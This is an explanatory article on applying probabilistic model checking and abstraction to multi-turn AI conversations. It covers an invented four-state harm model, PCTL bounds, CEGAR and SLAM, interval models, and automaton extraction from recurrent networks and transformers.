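# Abstraction-based model checking of multi-turn AI conversations

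## What does it mean to model-check a conversation?

Model checking is a method for establishing whether a system meets a specification. An engineer describes the system as a finite set of states with rules for moving between them, and writes the requirement as a formula. A program called a model checker then examines every behaviour the description allows. It either confirms the requirement or returns a counterexample, a run of the model that breaks it. Computer scientists developed the method for hardware and software, with requirements such as "no two threads hold the same lock at once". A later branch, probabilistic model checking, assigns probabilities to the moves between states, so it can calculate the chance that an airbag fails to deploy or that a network delivers a message within five milliseconds.

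A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers usually test a model by running many conversations and counting the bad ones, which can miss whatever the testers did not try. A model checker would cover every conversation up to a given length, so it might support a claim like "harmful content does not appear within 20 turns". Researchers already use model checking on agents, which are language models that plan and take actions. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of this kind in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and found that model checking was the most common algorithmic basis. They found no approach that was at once sound (its positive verdicts are true of the real system), complete, scalable, faithful to the meaning of the requirement and compatible with a useful agent. Their review leaves out chatbots that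 only talk.

### Conversations as states and transitions

A turn of a conversation consists of a user's message and the language model's response. To treat the conversation as a system that moves between states, one has to decide what to record after each turn. This record is the *state*. A *transition* is the move from one state to the next, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states that one conversation passes through. A *label* is a simple fact about a state, such as "harmful", that can appear in a formula.

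Consider an example with four states, each of which describes the latest turn:

- *ordinary*: the user asked for nothing sensitive and got a normal answer;
- *probing*: the user edged towards forbidden material, and the response was harmless;
- *refused*: the language model declined the request;
- *harmful*: the response contained the forbidden material.

A judge, either a classifier or a second language model, has to read each turn and decide which of the four applies. Suppose the user can send two kinds of message, an ordinary one and a "push" towards the forbidden material. The table gives the probability of each next state. The numbers are invented for illustration.

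| Current state | After an ordinary message | After a push |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | ordinary 1 | probing 1 |
| probing | ordinary 1 | probing 0.50, refused 0.45, harmful 0.05 |
| refused | ordinary 1 | probing 0.40, refused 0.60 |
| harmful | harmful 1 | harmful 1 |

The last row makes *harmful* a trap. Once the material is out, the conversation counts as a failure whatever happens afterwards.

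This table is a *Markov decision process*. At each transition, the user picks an action, and the next state is then drawn at random from that action's distribution. A Markov decision process can also have the language model pick the actions. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) uses one to describe an environment in which the model chooses actions in response to prompts about matters such as a low fuel level.

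Replacing the user's choices with fixed probabilities turns the model into a *Markov chain*. Suppose that a typical user pushes 10% of the time in an ordinary conversation, 40% of the time when already probing, and 50% of the time after a refusal. Combining these rates with the probabilities in the table gives each state a single distribution over next states. From *probing*, for instance, the conversation returns to *ordinary* with probability 0.6, stays in *probing* with 0.2, moves to *refused* with 0.18 and reaches *harmful* with 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. From *refused*, it returns to *ordinary* with probability 0.5, moves to *probing* with 0.2 and stays in *refused* with 0.3. From *ordinary*, it stays in *ordinary* with probability 0.9 and moves to *probing* with 0.1.

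Both models assume the Markov property, which means that what comes next depends only on the current state (and the action, if there is one), not on the earlier history. This is a strong assumption with only four labels, because it implies that a user who starts probing for the first time has exactly the same prospects as one who has returned to probing after six refusals.

### Three requirements as formulas

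Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about order in time. In 1977, Amir Pnueli proposed using it to verify programs. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic: G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "in the next state" and U for "until".

"Harm never occurs" becomes G ¬harmful, where ¬ means "not". The four-state example fails this requirement, and a model checker would return the trajectory *ordinary, probing, harmful* as its counterexample. A single possible violation is enough to fail the requirement, however improbable it is.

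"A refusal stays in force until the request changes" is harder to write as a formula. One version is G (refused → X (refused W changed)), where the arrow means "implies". W is the weak form of "until", which allows the user to repeat the same request forever. The ordinary U would also require the user to change the request eventually, which no developer can promise. The X makes the check start at the next state. Without it, if the refused request was itself new, it would count as the change and the refusal could end immediately. The four states in the example do not record what the user asked for, so none of them has the label "changed", and a model checker cannot evaluate the formula until somebody adds that information.

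The third requirement is that harm occurs within k turns with probability at most 0.01. This needs PCTL, probabilistic computation tree logic, which Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, present as an extension of an older temporal logic. Its new ingredient is an operator P with a threshold. The requirement becomes

P≤0.01 [ F≤k harmful ]

and a state satisfies it if the trajectories that start there and reach *harmful* within k turns have a total probability of at most 0.01. One can also leave the threshold out and write P=? [ F≤k harmful ], in which case the model checker returns the probability itself.

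Without the turn limit, the probability of harm in the example chain would be exactly 1, because every state other than *harmful* has some route to *harmful*, and *harmful* has no exit. It would still be 1 if the 0.05 in the table were one millionth.

### Stepping backwards over the turns

The model checker finds the probability by working backwards from the end of the conversation. It could also list every trajectory and add up the probabilities of the bad ones, but 20 turns through four states make up to 4^20 trajectories, about a trillion.

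Start with no turns left. The probability of harm is then 1 in the state *harmful* and 0 in the other three. With one turn left, the probability in each state is the average of those values, weighted by the chance of moving to each next state. Only *probing* has a direct route to *harmful*, so its value becomes 0.02 while *ordinary* and *refused* stay at 0. With two turns left, the same averaging applies to the new values. For *probing* it gives

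0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.18 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.024,

and for *ordinary* it gives 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. Each further turn repeats the step.

| Turns left | ordinary | probing | refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0200 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0020 | 0.0240 | 0.0040 |
| 3 | 0.0042 | 0.0267 | 0.0070 |
| 4 | 0.0065 | 0.0291 | 0.0095 |
| 5 | 0.0087 | 0.0314 | 0.0119 |
| 6 | 0.0110 | 0.0337 | 0.0142 |

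A conversation that starts in *ordinary* meets the requirement for k = 5, where the probability is 0.0087, but fails it for k = 6, where the probability is 0.0110. Over 20 turns the probability is about 0.042. A conversation that starts in *probing* fails the requirement from the first turn.

Each step multiplies a matrix by a vector, so the work grows with the number of turns, not the number of trajectories. The result is exact for the chain and requires no sampling. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues call the same recursion value iteration in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*. They use it to approximate the chance of *ever* reaching a target, and they warn that the usual stopping rule does not guarantee a given precision. A requirement with a turn limit avoids this problem because the recursion stops after exactly k steps.

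### Who is the user?

The figure of 0.042 depends on the user's habits as much as on the language model. There are three common ways to represent the user, and "safe" means something different under each.

The calculation above used a *fixed distribution*, in which the user pushes at known rates. *Lumos* (2025), a system for certifying language models, includes specifications of this sort. A program draws each question at random from a graph of related questions, by a rule that depends on whether the language model complied with the last one. A simple search for typical refusal phrases determines whether it complied. The simulated user can therefore adapt to the responses, but the distribution still counts as fixed because the rule for adapting is fixed. The result is an average over a population. "Probability 0.042" means that about 42 conversations in a thousand go wrong if users behave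 as described. It is no guarantee about any particular user, and it no longer holds when the population changes, for example after somebody publishes a trick that works.

The alternative is to give the user *free choice*. Kwiatkowska and Parker use probability for behaviour whose distribution is known and free choice for an unknown environment. The model is now the full Markov decision process, and the only change to the backward computation is that it takes the maximum over the user's two actions in each state instead of an average. In the example, this raises the probability of harm within 20 turns from 0.042 to about 0.41. Taking the minimum gives 0, because a user who never pushes never sees harm. The requirement P≤0.01 [ F≤20 harmful ] holds in a Markov decision process only if it holds for every way of choosing, so it must be checked against the maximum.

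The strategy that achieves the maximum mixes ordinary messages with pushes. After a refusal, with three or more turns left, the best move is to return to ordinary talk, because a push from *refused* leads back to *probing* only 40% of the time, whereas an ordinary message followed by a push always gets there. With exactly two turns left, there is no time for this detour, so it is better to push at once. Forejt and colleagues note that without a time limit, there is always a worst-case strategy that depends only on the current state. With a limit, the best move can also depend on the number of turns left, as it does here.

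A low maximum would be very useful because it would cover every user, including those who adapt, cooperate or know the language model's weaknesses in advance. But it would also cover users who could not exist. If the actions are all possible messages and not just two kinds, free choice includes a user who has no way of finding the one string in a vast number that defeats every safeguard, yet types it on the first attempt. Because the maximum has to allow for this user, it may be close to 1 even for a language model that nobody could break in practice.

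An *adversary with a limited budget* falls between these two cases. Suppose the user chooses freely but can push at most three times in 20 turns. The modeller adds the number of pushes left to the state, so "probing with two pushes left" and "probing with none left" are now different states, and the four original states become sixteen. The rest of the model stays the same. The first push only moves the conversation to *probing*. The second succeeds with probability 0.05. The third can succeed only if the conversation is still in *probing*, which has probability 0.5, so it adds 0.5 × 0.05 and brings the worst-case total to 0.075. With a budget of two pushes the worst case is 0.05, and with one push it is 0.

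So a strict requirement of 0.01 holds against an adversary with one push and fails against an adversary with two. The verdict depends on the budget, and a developer who relies on it needs some reason to think the adversary is limited to that budget. The developer could enforce the limit, for instance by closing the conversation after the first push, but this works only as well as the judge that recognises a push. A budget could also limit other things, such as the number of tokens the adversary can send or the computing power available for finding a good attack, but those limits are harder to translate into a counter.

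### Why the exact model is out of reach

The four-state example is convenient because somebody made it up. Could one skip the invention and check the language model itself?

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, prove that a language model with a finite vocabulary and a finite context window is equivalent to a finite Markov chain. The context window is the stretch of text that the model can take into account. The states of the chain are all the token sequences that fit in the window. In each transition, the model appends a token with the probability it assigns to that token, and when the window is full, the oldest token drops out. The Markov property holds at this level because the next token depends only on the contents of the window.

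With T tokens in the vocabulary and a window of K tokens, the number of states is

T + T² + … + T^K = T(T^K − 1)/(T − 1).

A language model with two tokens and a context window of three has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, one for each possible sequence. Zekri and colleagues built this chain by training a very small language model on a string of 40 zeros and ones, prompting it with every possible sequence, and recording the probabilities in a 14-by-14 matrix. Most of the entries are zero because each sequence has only two possible successors.

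The equivalence holds only if the network's weights and sampling settings stay fixed, including the temperature, which controls how often the language model picks unlikely tokens. An update to the language model therefore produces a different chain. Old text must leave the window by a definite rule, and the window must contain everything that influences the response. If the product also has a memory of past conversations, a search tool or a separate safety filter, the state must include their contents too. The chain describes a language model writing on its own. In a conversation, the user writes some of the tokens, so the exact model also needs one of the three kinds of user described above and a marker for whose turn it is to write.

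Under plain sampling, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary some positive probability. The chain can therefore go from any full window to any other within K steps, a fact that Zekri and colleagues use. Some of those windows contain harmful text, so G ¬harmful is false of every language model sampled this way, however well its developers trained it. Many deployed systems discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which removes some of these trajectories, but there is no general reason to expect it to remove all the harmful ones. For the exact model, the interesting question is usually how probable harm is.

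Unfortunately, nobody can compute the answer, because the chain has too many states. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 1,000 give about 10^5000 states, each with 100,000 possible successors, and current products have far longer windows. The time needed to check a PCTL formula on a Markov chain grows only polynomially with the number of states, but that is still far too long for a chain of this size. The largest model in a comparison by Forejt and colleagues had about 1.9 million states, and their fastest method took 14 seconds on it. Faster computers and better data structures have since made it possible to check larger models, but not models thousands of orders of magnitude larger. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) also conclude that modelling a language model's full output token by token is possible in theory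 but impractical, because the number of possible texts grows too quickly.

Nobody could fill in such a chain by observation either, because almost every state of the exact model is a text that people have never written and never will. For GPT-3, a language model from 2020, Zekri and colleagues estimate about 10^9632 non-zero transition probabilities, compared with roughly 5 × 10^11 tokens of training text.

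Any model that a computer can check must therefore be much smaller, so each of its states must stand for an enormous number of contexts. This was easy with older dialogue systems, because their designers wrote down the states and permitted moves in advance. A language model has no such predefined states or moves. Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026) point out in *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification* that it contains no explicit record of commitments, beliefs or intentions for a verifier to rely on, and they list the mapping from real conversations to formal states among the open problems.

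The exact chain would support a guarantee, under its assumptions, but it is too large for any computer to store. The four-state chain can be checked with a few lines of arithmetic, but nothing yet shows that its results apply to any real language model. The problem is to find a model smaller than the exact chain that would still support a guarantee.

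## How does abstraction keep a guarantee sound in hardware and software?

Chip designers faced this problem long before large language models. A circuit with 500 one-bit registers has up to 2^500 states, about 10^150, which is far too many to list. Designers use abstraction to group the states of the *concrete system* (the real design) into a few blocks, then check a small model with one state per block. Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, built such models without examining the full one, and verified a circuit with more than 10^1300 states. So the method can work even when the number of states is huge, provided that the small model keeps every behaviour that could break the requirement.

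### Merging states without losing behaviour

An *abstraction function*, h, maps each concrete state to one of finitely many abstract states. The concrete states that share an abstract state form a block. In *existential abstraction*, the standard construction, two rules then determine how the abstract model moves:

- A block is a starting state if at least one concrete state in it is a starting state.
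- There is a transition from block A to block B if at least one state in A has a transition to at least one state in B.

The abstract transition A → B exists exactly when there are concrete states s and t with h(s) = A, h(t) = B and s → t. One such pair is enough, even if no other state in A has a transition into B. The abstract model therefore allows everything the concrete system can do and usually some things it cannot, which makes it an *over-approximation*.

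If the abstract model never reaches a bad block, meaning a block that contains at least one bad state, then the concrete system never reaches a bad state. We can show this by taking any trajectory of the concrete system, s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, and replacing each state with its block.

1. The state s₀ is a starting state, so its block is a starting state of the abstract model.
2. Each concrete move from one state to the next is an example of a transition between their blocks, so the abstract model has that transition too.
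3. The sequence of blocks is therefore a trajectory of the abstract model.
4. If sₙ were bad, its block would be bad, and the abstract model would reach a bad block after all.

The last step depends on how the blocks are labelled. Labelling each block by its typical member would hide a single bad state among a million harmless ones, so a verdict that the system never reaches a bad state could be false. Labelling a block bad if it contains any bad state is safe, though it can cause false alarms.

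The same argument covers much more than claims that something never happens. In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2003) state the result for a large family of temporal-logic formulas that make a claim about every trajectory, provided that no block mixes states with different labels. This family includes the requirement that a refusal stays in force until the request changes. It excludes "the user can always find a way back to ordinary conversation", which claims that some trajectory exists, because the abstract model might contain such a trajectory when the original model does not.

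The converse fails for the same reason. A traffic light goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. Clarke and colleagues merge green and yellow into a single state, *go*. The move from green to yellow becomes a transition from *go* to itself, so the abstract light can stay in *go* forever. The abstract model therefore violates the requirement that the light always returns to red, even though the real light meets it. A violation that the concrete system cannot produce is called a *spurious counterexample*.

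A model can instead leave out some of the system's behaviours. Any violation found in it is then real, but finding none does not prove that the system has none. The same is true of ordinary testing.

### Using false alarms to improve the model

A spurious counterexample shows where the abstract model is too coarse, and counterexample-guided abstraction refinement uses it to repair the model automatically. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) describes a loop that builds an abstract model, checks it, tests any counterexample against the concrete system, and splits a block if the counterexample is spurious.

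Consider a counter that starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step, modulo 8. It runs through 0, 2, 4 and 6 and then returns to 0. State 5 is bad. The counter obviously never gets there, but an unlucky choice of blocks hides this. Let A = {0, 1, 2, 3}, B = {4, 6, 7} and C = {5}. Existential abstraction gives these transitions, each with a concrete pair that justifies it:

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
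| A | 0 → 2 | 2 → 4 | 3 → 5 |
| B | 6 → 0 | 4 → 6 | none |
| C | none | 5 → 7 | none |

The counter starts in A, and A has a transition to C, so the model checker returns the counterexample *A, C*.

The test starts from 0, the only concrete starting state in A. The successor of 0 is 2, which is not in C, so no concrete trajectory follows this path and the counterexample is spurious. For longer counterexamples, the algorithm likewise carries a set of concrete states forward, keeping at each step only the successors that lie in the next block. If any states are left at the end, the violation is real. If the set becomes empty, the last non-empty set shows where the abstract path diverges from the real system.

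This counterexample arises because block A groups states 0 and 3. The counter is actually in state 0, which has no transition to 5. Only state 3 has that transition, and the counter is never there. Any split of A that separates 0 from 3 removes the counterexample, and states 1 and 2 can go on either side.

A good choice is to split every block by the predicate "x is odd". The blocks become {0, 2}, {1, 3}, {4, 6}, {7} and {5}. Adding 2 never turns an even number into an odd one, so from {0, 2} the abstract model can only reach {0, 2} and {4, 6}. The model checker shows that 5 is unreachable in the abstract model, so by the argument above it is also unreachable in the real counter.

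The automatic procedure splits only the block where the test failed and puts the undecided states on the same side as 3, which gives {0} and {1, 2, 3}. This split produces a new spurious counterexample, from {0} to {1, 2, 3} to {5}. Continuing this way takes four rounds of refinement and ends with seven blocks for eight states. The proof is valid, but the model is hardly smaller than the original. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the smallest adequate refinement is NP-hard, which means no efficient algorithm for it is known, so they use a fast method that may split more than necessary.

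The loop always stops on a finite concrete system, because each round adds at least one block and there cannot be more blocks than states. How soon it stops depends largely on the first set of blocks, which Clarke and colleagues take from the program text. They put two states in the same block if each condition in the program and the requirement is either true in both states or false in both. For two variables that each range over 0, 1 and 2, with the conditions x = y, x < y and y = 2, this groups the nine combinations of values into five blocks.

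They tried the method on a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 registers. Two other advanced model checkers failed to verify the design. The new one succeeded after three rounds of refinement and exposed a previously unknown bug.

### From circuits to Windows drivers

In software, variables may take infinitely many values, so a program's states cannot all be enumerated. Graf and Saidi (1997), in *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS*, introduced *predicate abstraction* for such systems. The user picks predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the variables, such as "x is odd" or "x > 0". An abstract state records which predicates are true, so ten predicates give at most 1,024 abstract states, however many concrete states there are.

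A theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs, works out the transitions. For each abstract state, each program step and each predicate, it tries to prove that the predicate must be true after the step, and then that it must be false. In the example of the counter, the instruction adds 2, so the prover can show that if x is odd before the step, x is odd after it. If neither proof succeeds, the abstract model allows both values. This may happen because both can occur, or because the prover is too weak to find a proof that exists. A weak prover can therefore make the model less precise by adding behaviours the program doesn't have, but the model stays sound because it still includes every behaviour the program does have.

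Graf and Saidi applied this to the alternating bit protocol, in which a sender and a receiver attach a single bit to each message to keep track of what has arrived. They wanted to prove that the list of received messages always matches the list of sent ones, except that the latest may be missing. The prover had to attempt 34 proofs to build the model, which had five states. The model was too coarse to prove the requirement until they added one more predicate, about the last message sent.

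Microsoft turned the idea into a product for checking device drivers, the programs that connect the operating system to hardware. *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova et al., 2006) attributes 85% of system crashes in Windows XP to driver bugs. Drivers must follow rules about how they call Windows, such as acquiring and releasing a lock in strict alternation. Microsoft's checker, SLAM, translates a driver written in C into a program with the same branches, loops and procedure calls but only true-or-false variables, one for each predicate. It then runs the refinement loop on this simplified program.

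Ball, Levin and Rajamani (2011), in *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*, illustrate the loop with a driver that acquires a lock if x > 0 and later releases it if x > 0. At first, SLAM tracks only whether the lock is held, so it assumes that each branch may be taken or skipped. It finds a path that skips the first branch and takes the second, which would release a lock that the driver never acquired. SLAM then combines the conditions along this path into one formula, which requires x > 0 to be both false and true, so no input can produce the path. SLAM adds the predicate "x > 0", and the next round proves that the driver obeys the locking rule.

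During the development of Windows 7, Microsoft ran the resulting tool after all its other checks, and it still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers. In a run of 8,000 checks, each testing one driver against one rule, more than 97% ended in a proof or a reported bug within the 20-minute limit. For a C program, the loop may keep adding predicates forever. Stopping it early leaves the question open but does not produce a false proof. SLAM also could not handle programs with hundreds of thousands of lines.

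The proofs depend on some assumptions outside the driver's code. A driver does nothing until Windows calls it, so Microsoft's engineers wrote a simplified model of Windows by hand. The model can call any of the driver's entry points, and it allows a request to Windows to either succeed or fail. This resembles a conversation in which the user may send anything. Ball, Levin and Rajamani say that these stand-ins should ideally over-approximate the real functions, meaning that they allow everything the real functions can do and possibly more. If a stand-in omits something that Windows does, a driver can pass the check and still crash.

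The checker itself can also be wrong. While developing SLAM's successor, Ball, Bounimova and colleagues (*SLAM2*, 2010) found that the original sometimes removed too many transitions from the abstract model and so "verified" programs it should not have. They call this a real but little acknowledged problem with verification tools. SLAM2 also cut the share of checks that ended in a false alarm or no useful result from 25.7% to under 4% on one large class of drivers.

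### Merging states that carry probabilities

Existential abstraction records whether a transition is possible, but not how likely it is. Calculating the chance of harm within 20 turns requires transition probabilities in the small model, and the states in a block may have different probabilities.

The merged model is exact if they agree. Write P(s, t) for the probability of moving from s to t. A Markov chain is *lumpable* for a given choice of blocks if, for every pair of blocks A and B and every two states s and s′ in A,

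Σ P(s, t) = Σ P(s′, t), where both sums run over all t in B.

Every state in block A must have the same total probability of moving into block B, however that total is divided among the states of B. The merged process is a Markov chain with the same transition probabilities from every starting distribution if and only if this condition holds. Once the current block is known, knowing the exact state does not improve a prediction of the next block.

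The four-state conversation with a typical user, from the previous section, does not allow much merging. Combining *probing* and *refused* into a single state, *sensitive*, violates the condition because the next turn is harmful with probability 0.02 from *probing* and 0 from *refused*. Combining *ordinary* with *refused* also violates it, because they move to *probing* with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, respectively.

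In *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing (Preliminary Report)*, Larsen and Skou (1989) developed a corresponding idea for systems with actions, such as a Markov decision process. A *probabilistic bisimulation* groups states so that, under every action, all members of a group have the same probability of moving into each group. If the members also share their labels, they satisfy exactly the same PCTL formulas. A formula then holds in the small model exactly when it holds in the full model, so spurious counterexamples cannot arise.

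Bisimulation requires exactly equal probabilities, so two states that lead to harm with probabilities 0.05 and 0.0501 are not bisimilar, even though the difference is negligible. Approximate bisimulation allows the probability of moving from any concrete state into any set of blocks to differ from the abstract model's figure by at most ε. Each turn can then add at most ε to the error, so after k turns the probability of harm is off by at most kε. Keeping this bound below 0.01 over 20 turns requires ε below 0.0005. In the *sensitive* example, the best single row of probabilities still leaves ε = 0.06. The bound over 20 turns is then 1.2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

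An *interval model* handles the disagreement better. It stores a lower and an upper probability for each transition, wide enough to include the values for every state in the block. For *sensitive*, the probability of returning to *ordinary* lies between 0.5 and 0.6, that of staying in *sensitive* between 0.38 and 0.5, and that of reaching *harmful* between 0 and 0.02. The backward calculation from the previous section still works, but at each turn it uses the worst distribution that fits the intervals to get an upper bound on harm, and the best one to get a lower bound. The true distribution always fits the intervals, so the true probability of harm lies between the two bounds.

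| Turns, starting from *ordinary* | Exact chain | Interval model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0065 | 0 to 0.0078 |
| 5 | 0.0087 | 0 to 0.0110 |
| 20 | 0.042 | 0 to 0.058 |

The interval model is enough to prove that the probability of harm is at most 0.01 over four turns. Over five turns it is inconclusive, although the exact chain meets the requirement. The abstraction has again added a behaviour, since the worst distribution for *sensitive* combines the 0.02 chance of harm from *probing* with the lower chance of returning to *ordinary* from *refused*, and no real state has both. Splitting *sensitive* into *probing* and *refused* would remove the problem.

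The interval model's upper bound of 0.058 is not far above the true 0.042, whereas the simple error bound was useless. The interval model does better because it tracks which probabilities vary and by how much. It is sound only if the intervals cover every state in the block, and taking the lowest and highest values from a few hundred measured states would not ensure this.

### What a language model supplies

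All these methods need transition rules that let one reason about a whole block at once. A language model does have exact rules, its weights and the code that runs them, and anyone with access to these can compute the probability of each next token in a particular context. But an abstract transition requires knowing what can happen from *any* context in a block. For the counter, one line of proof shows what "add 2" does to every odd number. No comparably short rule describes what a language model does in all contexts where, say, the user is gradually moving towards forbidden material. The user's half of the conversation comes with no rules, so somebody has to write a model of the user, much as Microsoft's engineers wrote a model of Windows.

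The methods also need predicates with a definite truth value in each state. Some facts about a conversation qualify, such as the number of turns so far, whether a given string has appeared, and whether the software called an external tool. "Harmful" and "refused" do not, because they depend on a judge that makes mistakes. Defining "harmful" as "the judge outputs *harmful*" would make the predicate exact if the judge always gives the same answer to the same text. But the guarantee would then cover only the judge's output, so a dangerous response that the judge misses would not count as a violation.

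With a language model, a counterexample can be confirmed but is hard to rule out. Suppose the abstract model contains the path *ordinary, probing, harmful*. If somebody finds actual messages that lead to harm along this path, they can replay the conversation and confirm that the violation is real. A failed search is much less informative. SLAM can prove that no input produces a given path, and the counter's states are few enough to follow one by one, but for a language model the search would have to cover every conversation that fits the path. Without a proof that the counterexample is spurious, the refinement loop has no sound reason to discard it.

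Existential abstraction has a more basic problem with "never" requirements. Under plain sampling, harm is possible from every context, so every block gets a transition to *harmful*. No refinement will remove that transition because it isn't spurious, though it may be extremely improbable. An interval model suits such a system better because it can distinguish a probability of one in a billion from one in ten. But sound intervals would require an upper bound on the probability of harm that holds for every context in a block, including contexts nobody has ever written.

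## How well have finite models been extracted from neural networks?

Researchers have been extracting finite models from neural networks since the 1990s. Most of the early work used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a list of numbers, the *state vector*, after each symbol. Because a recurrent network already moves from state to state, extracting a finite model means grouping its enormous number of possible vectors into a few blocks. The result is usually a *deterministic finite automaton*, a machine that reads a string, follows exactly one transition per symbol, and accepts or rejects the string depending on its final state.

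In 1996, Omlin and Giles proposed dividing every component of the state vector into equal intervals and treating each combination of intervals as a block. With only two intervals per component, a vector of 50 numbers gives 2^50 blocks. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried this on their own networks. After 1,000 seconds, the automata often had more than 60,000 states and still covered almost none of the strings of length 1,000. They had much more success with a method that splits blocks only when there is evidence that a split is necessary.

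### Learning an automaton from queries

Their method uses L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an unknown automaton from a "teacher", which is anything that can answer two kinds of query. A *membership query* asks whether the unknown automaton accepts a particular string. An *equivalence query* proposes a complete automaton, and the teacher either confirms that it matches the unknown one or returns a string that one accepts and the other rejects.

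L* puts two strings in different states if adding the same suffix to both makes one acceptable and the other unacceptable. It records these results in a table with a row for each string and a column for each suffix, and strings with identical rows share a state. If the teacher always answers correctly, L* finds the smallest correct automaton in time that grows polynomially with its number of states. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the algorithm.

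The proof assumes a teacher that can answer both membership and equivalence queries. Running a neural network on a string answers a membership query, but an equivalence query concerns infinitely many strings, so it can't be answered this way. Weiss and colleagues instead answer it approximately, by comparing the proposed automaton with a finite partition of the network's state vectors.

Consider a network trained on the language Parity, which contains every string of zeros and ones with an odd number of ones. The network rejects the empty string and 0 but accepts 1, so L* needs at least two states. It then queries 10, which the network accepts, and 11, which it rejects. Both match rows already in the table. L* proposes an automaton with the states *even* and *odd*, in which reading a 1 switches the state and reading a 0 leaves it unchanged. The equivalence query then goes as follows:

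1. All state vectors start in a single block.
2. The procedure runs the network and the automaton side by side. After 0, the automaton is in *even*. After 1, it is in *odd*, but the network's vector is still in the only block there is. One block now corresponds to two states of the automaton, so either the partition is too coarse or the automaton is wrong.
3. To find out which, the procedure picks a suffix that separates *even* from *odd* (here the empty suffix will do) and runs the network on the strings involved. The network rejects the empty string and 0 and accepts 1, just as the automaton does, so the partition is at fault. If the network had disagreed with the automaton, the string would have gone back to L* as a counterexample.
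4. A support vector machine, a standard tool for drawing a boundary between two groups of points, splits the block. The vector after 1 is now on one side, and the vectors after 0 and the empty string are on the other.
5. The comparison starts again. Suppose that the vector after 10 falls in the *odd* block and the vector after 11 in the *even* block. No conflict remains, and the procedure accepts the automaton.

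This conclusion is based on five strings: the empty string, 0, 1, 10 and 11. The network might still misclassify every string longer than 20 symbols. To make such early agreement less likely, Weiss and colleagues make the first split much finer by dividing the vectors along the ten dimensions in which they differ most. But they state that agreement between the partition and the automaton does not guarantee that the automaton is equivalent to the network.

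The gap comes from how the partition gets its transitions. In existential abstraction, a block has a transition if any of its members has it. Here, a block has only the transitions of the first vector that reached it, and other vectors in the block may behave differently. The verdict "equivalent" can therefore be false, although every counterexample is real because the procedure runs the network to confirm it. A safety guarantee would need the "equivalent" verdict to be reliable.

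### Results on small languages

Weiss and colleagues first tested their method on the seven Tomita languages, a standard benchmark defined by simple rules such as "no three zeros in a row". Their automata have at most five states. The method recovered all seven automata from networks with 100 hidden units per layer, each in under two seconds.

They then generated random automata with ten states and a three-letter alphabet and trained networks with 50, 100 or 500 hidden units per layer on them. For one common type of recurrent network, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of test strings, including strings of 1,000 symbols. In 36 of a larger set of 54 experiments, the procedure accepted an automaton for exactly the network's target language. One of the others produced the false positive verdict described above, when the procedure accepted a two-state automaton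 that poorly matched a network trained on a language with only five states.

Another network learned to recognise strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order with letters scattered among them. It made no errors on 20,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. L* proposed the intended automaton after 9.5 seconds, but the procedure took another 85 seconds to find "aca11", a string the network wrongly accepts. A researcher who stopped after a minute would have had no sign that the network deviated from the automaton.

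The method is good at finding such errors even when it cannot produce a usable model. A network trained to recognise simple email addresses also had a perfect test score, yet the method found within seconds that the network wrongly accepts "25.net". Extraction then ran out of time, and the last complete automaton had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned.

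The benchmark, the Tomita languages, hardly changed between 2018 and 2025. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) reports that its extracted automata agree perfectly with networks trained on these languages and on a new version with numbers instead of symbols as inputs.

### Transformers have no state vector to partition

Today's language models are transformers, which use attention to draw on all the earlier tokens at every step instead of passing a fixed-size state vector from one token to the next. Software usually stores intermediate results to save time, but this store grows with the text. To apply the method above, one must first choose what to partition, and two papers from 2024 made different choices.

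Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, train a second network to imitate a transformer and extract an automaton from the second network. The transformer is BERT, which classifies whole texts. They train a recurrent network to give the same classifications as BERT, and to end each string with a state vector close to the 32 numbers from which BERT computes its classification. They then extract the automaton from the recurrent network with the method of Weiss and colleagues. BERT learned 11 of 16 artificial languages well, and on those the automaton agreed with BERT on 95% to 100% of strings. On four of the five languages that BERT failed to learn, agreement was between 69% and 76%.

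Adriaensen and Maene (2024) object in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* that an automaton obtained this way describes the intermediate network, not the transformer. They also consider the intermediate network unnecessary, because a transformer that recognises one of these languages must compute something equivalent to the automaton's current state from the whole string. One can therefore partition the transformer's activations just before the output layer.

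The results for Parity, the fifth unlearned language in the first paper, lend some support to this objection. The final automaton agreed with BERT on 99.6% of strings, although the intermediate network agreed with BERT on only 49.9%. If these figures come from the same strings, the automaton agreed with the intermediate network, which it was meant to describe, on at most about half of them. Perhaps BERT gave nearly the same answer to every string, which even a one-state automaton could reproduce. Either way, the high score is not evidence that the extraction worked as intended. Zhang and colleagues themselves call the state transitions a "simulation", because a transformer processes all its tokens at once.

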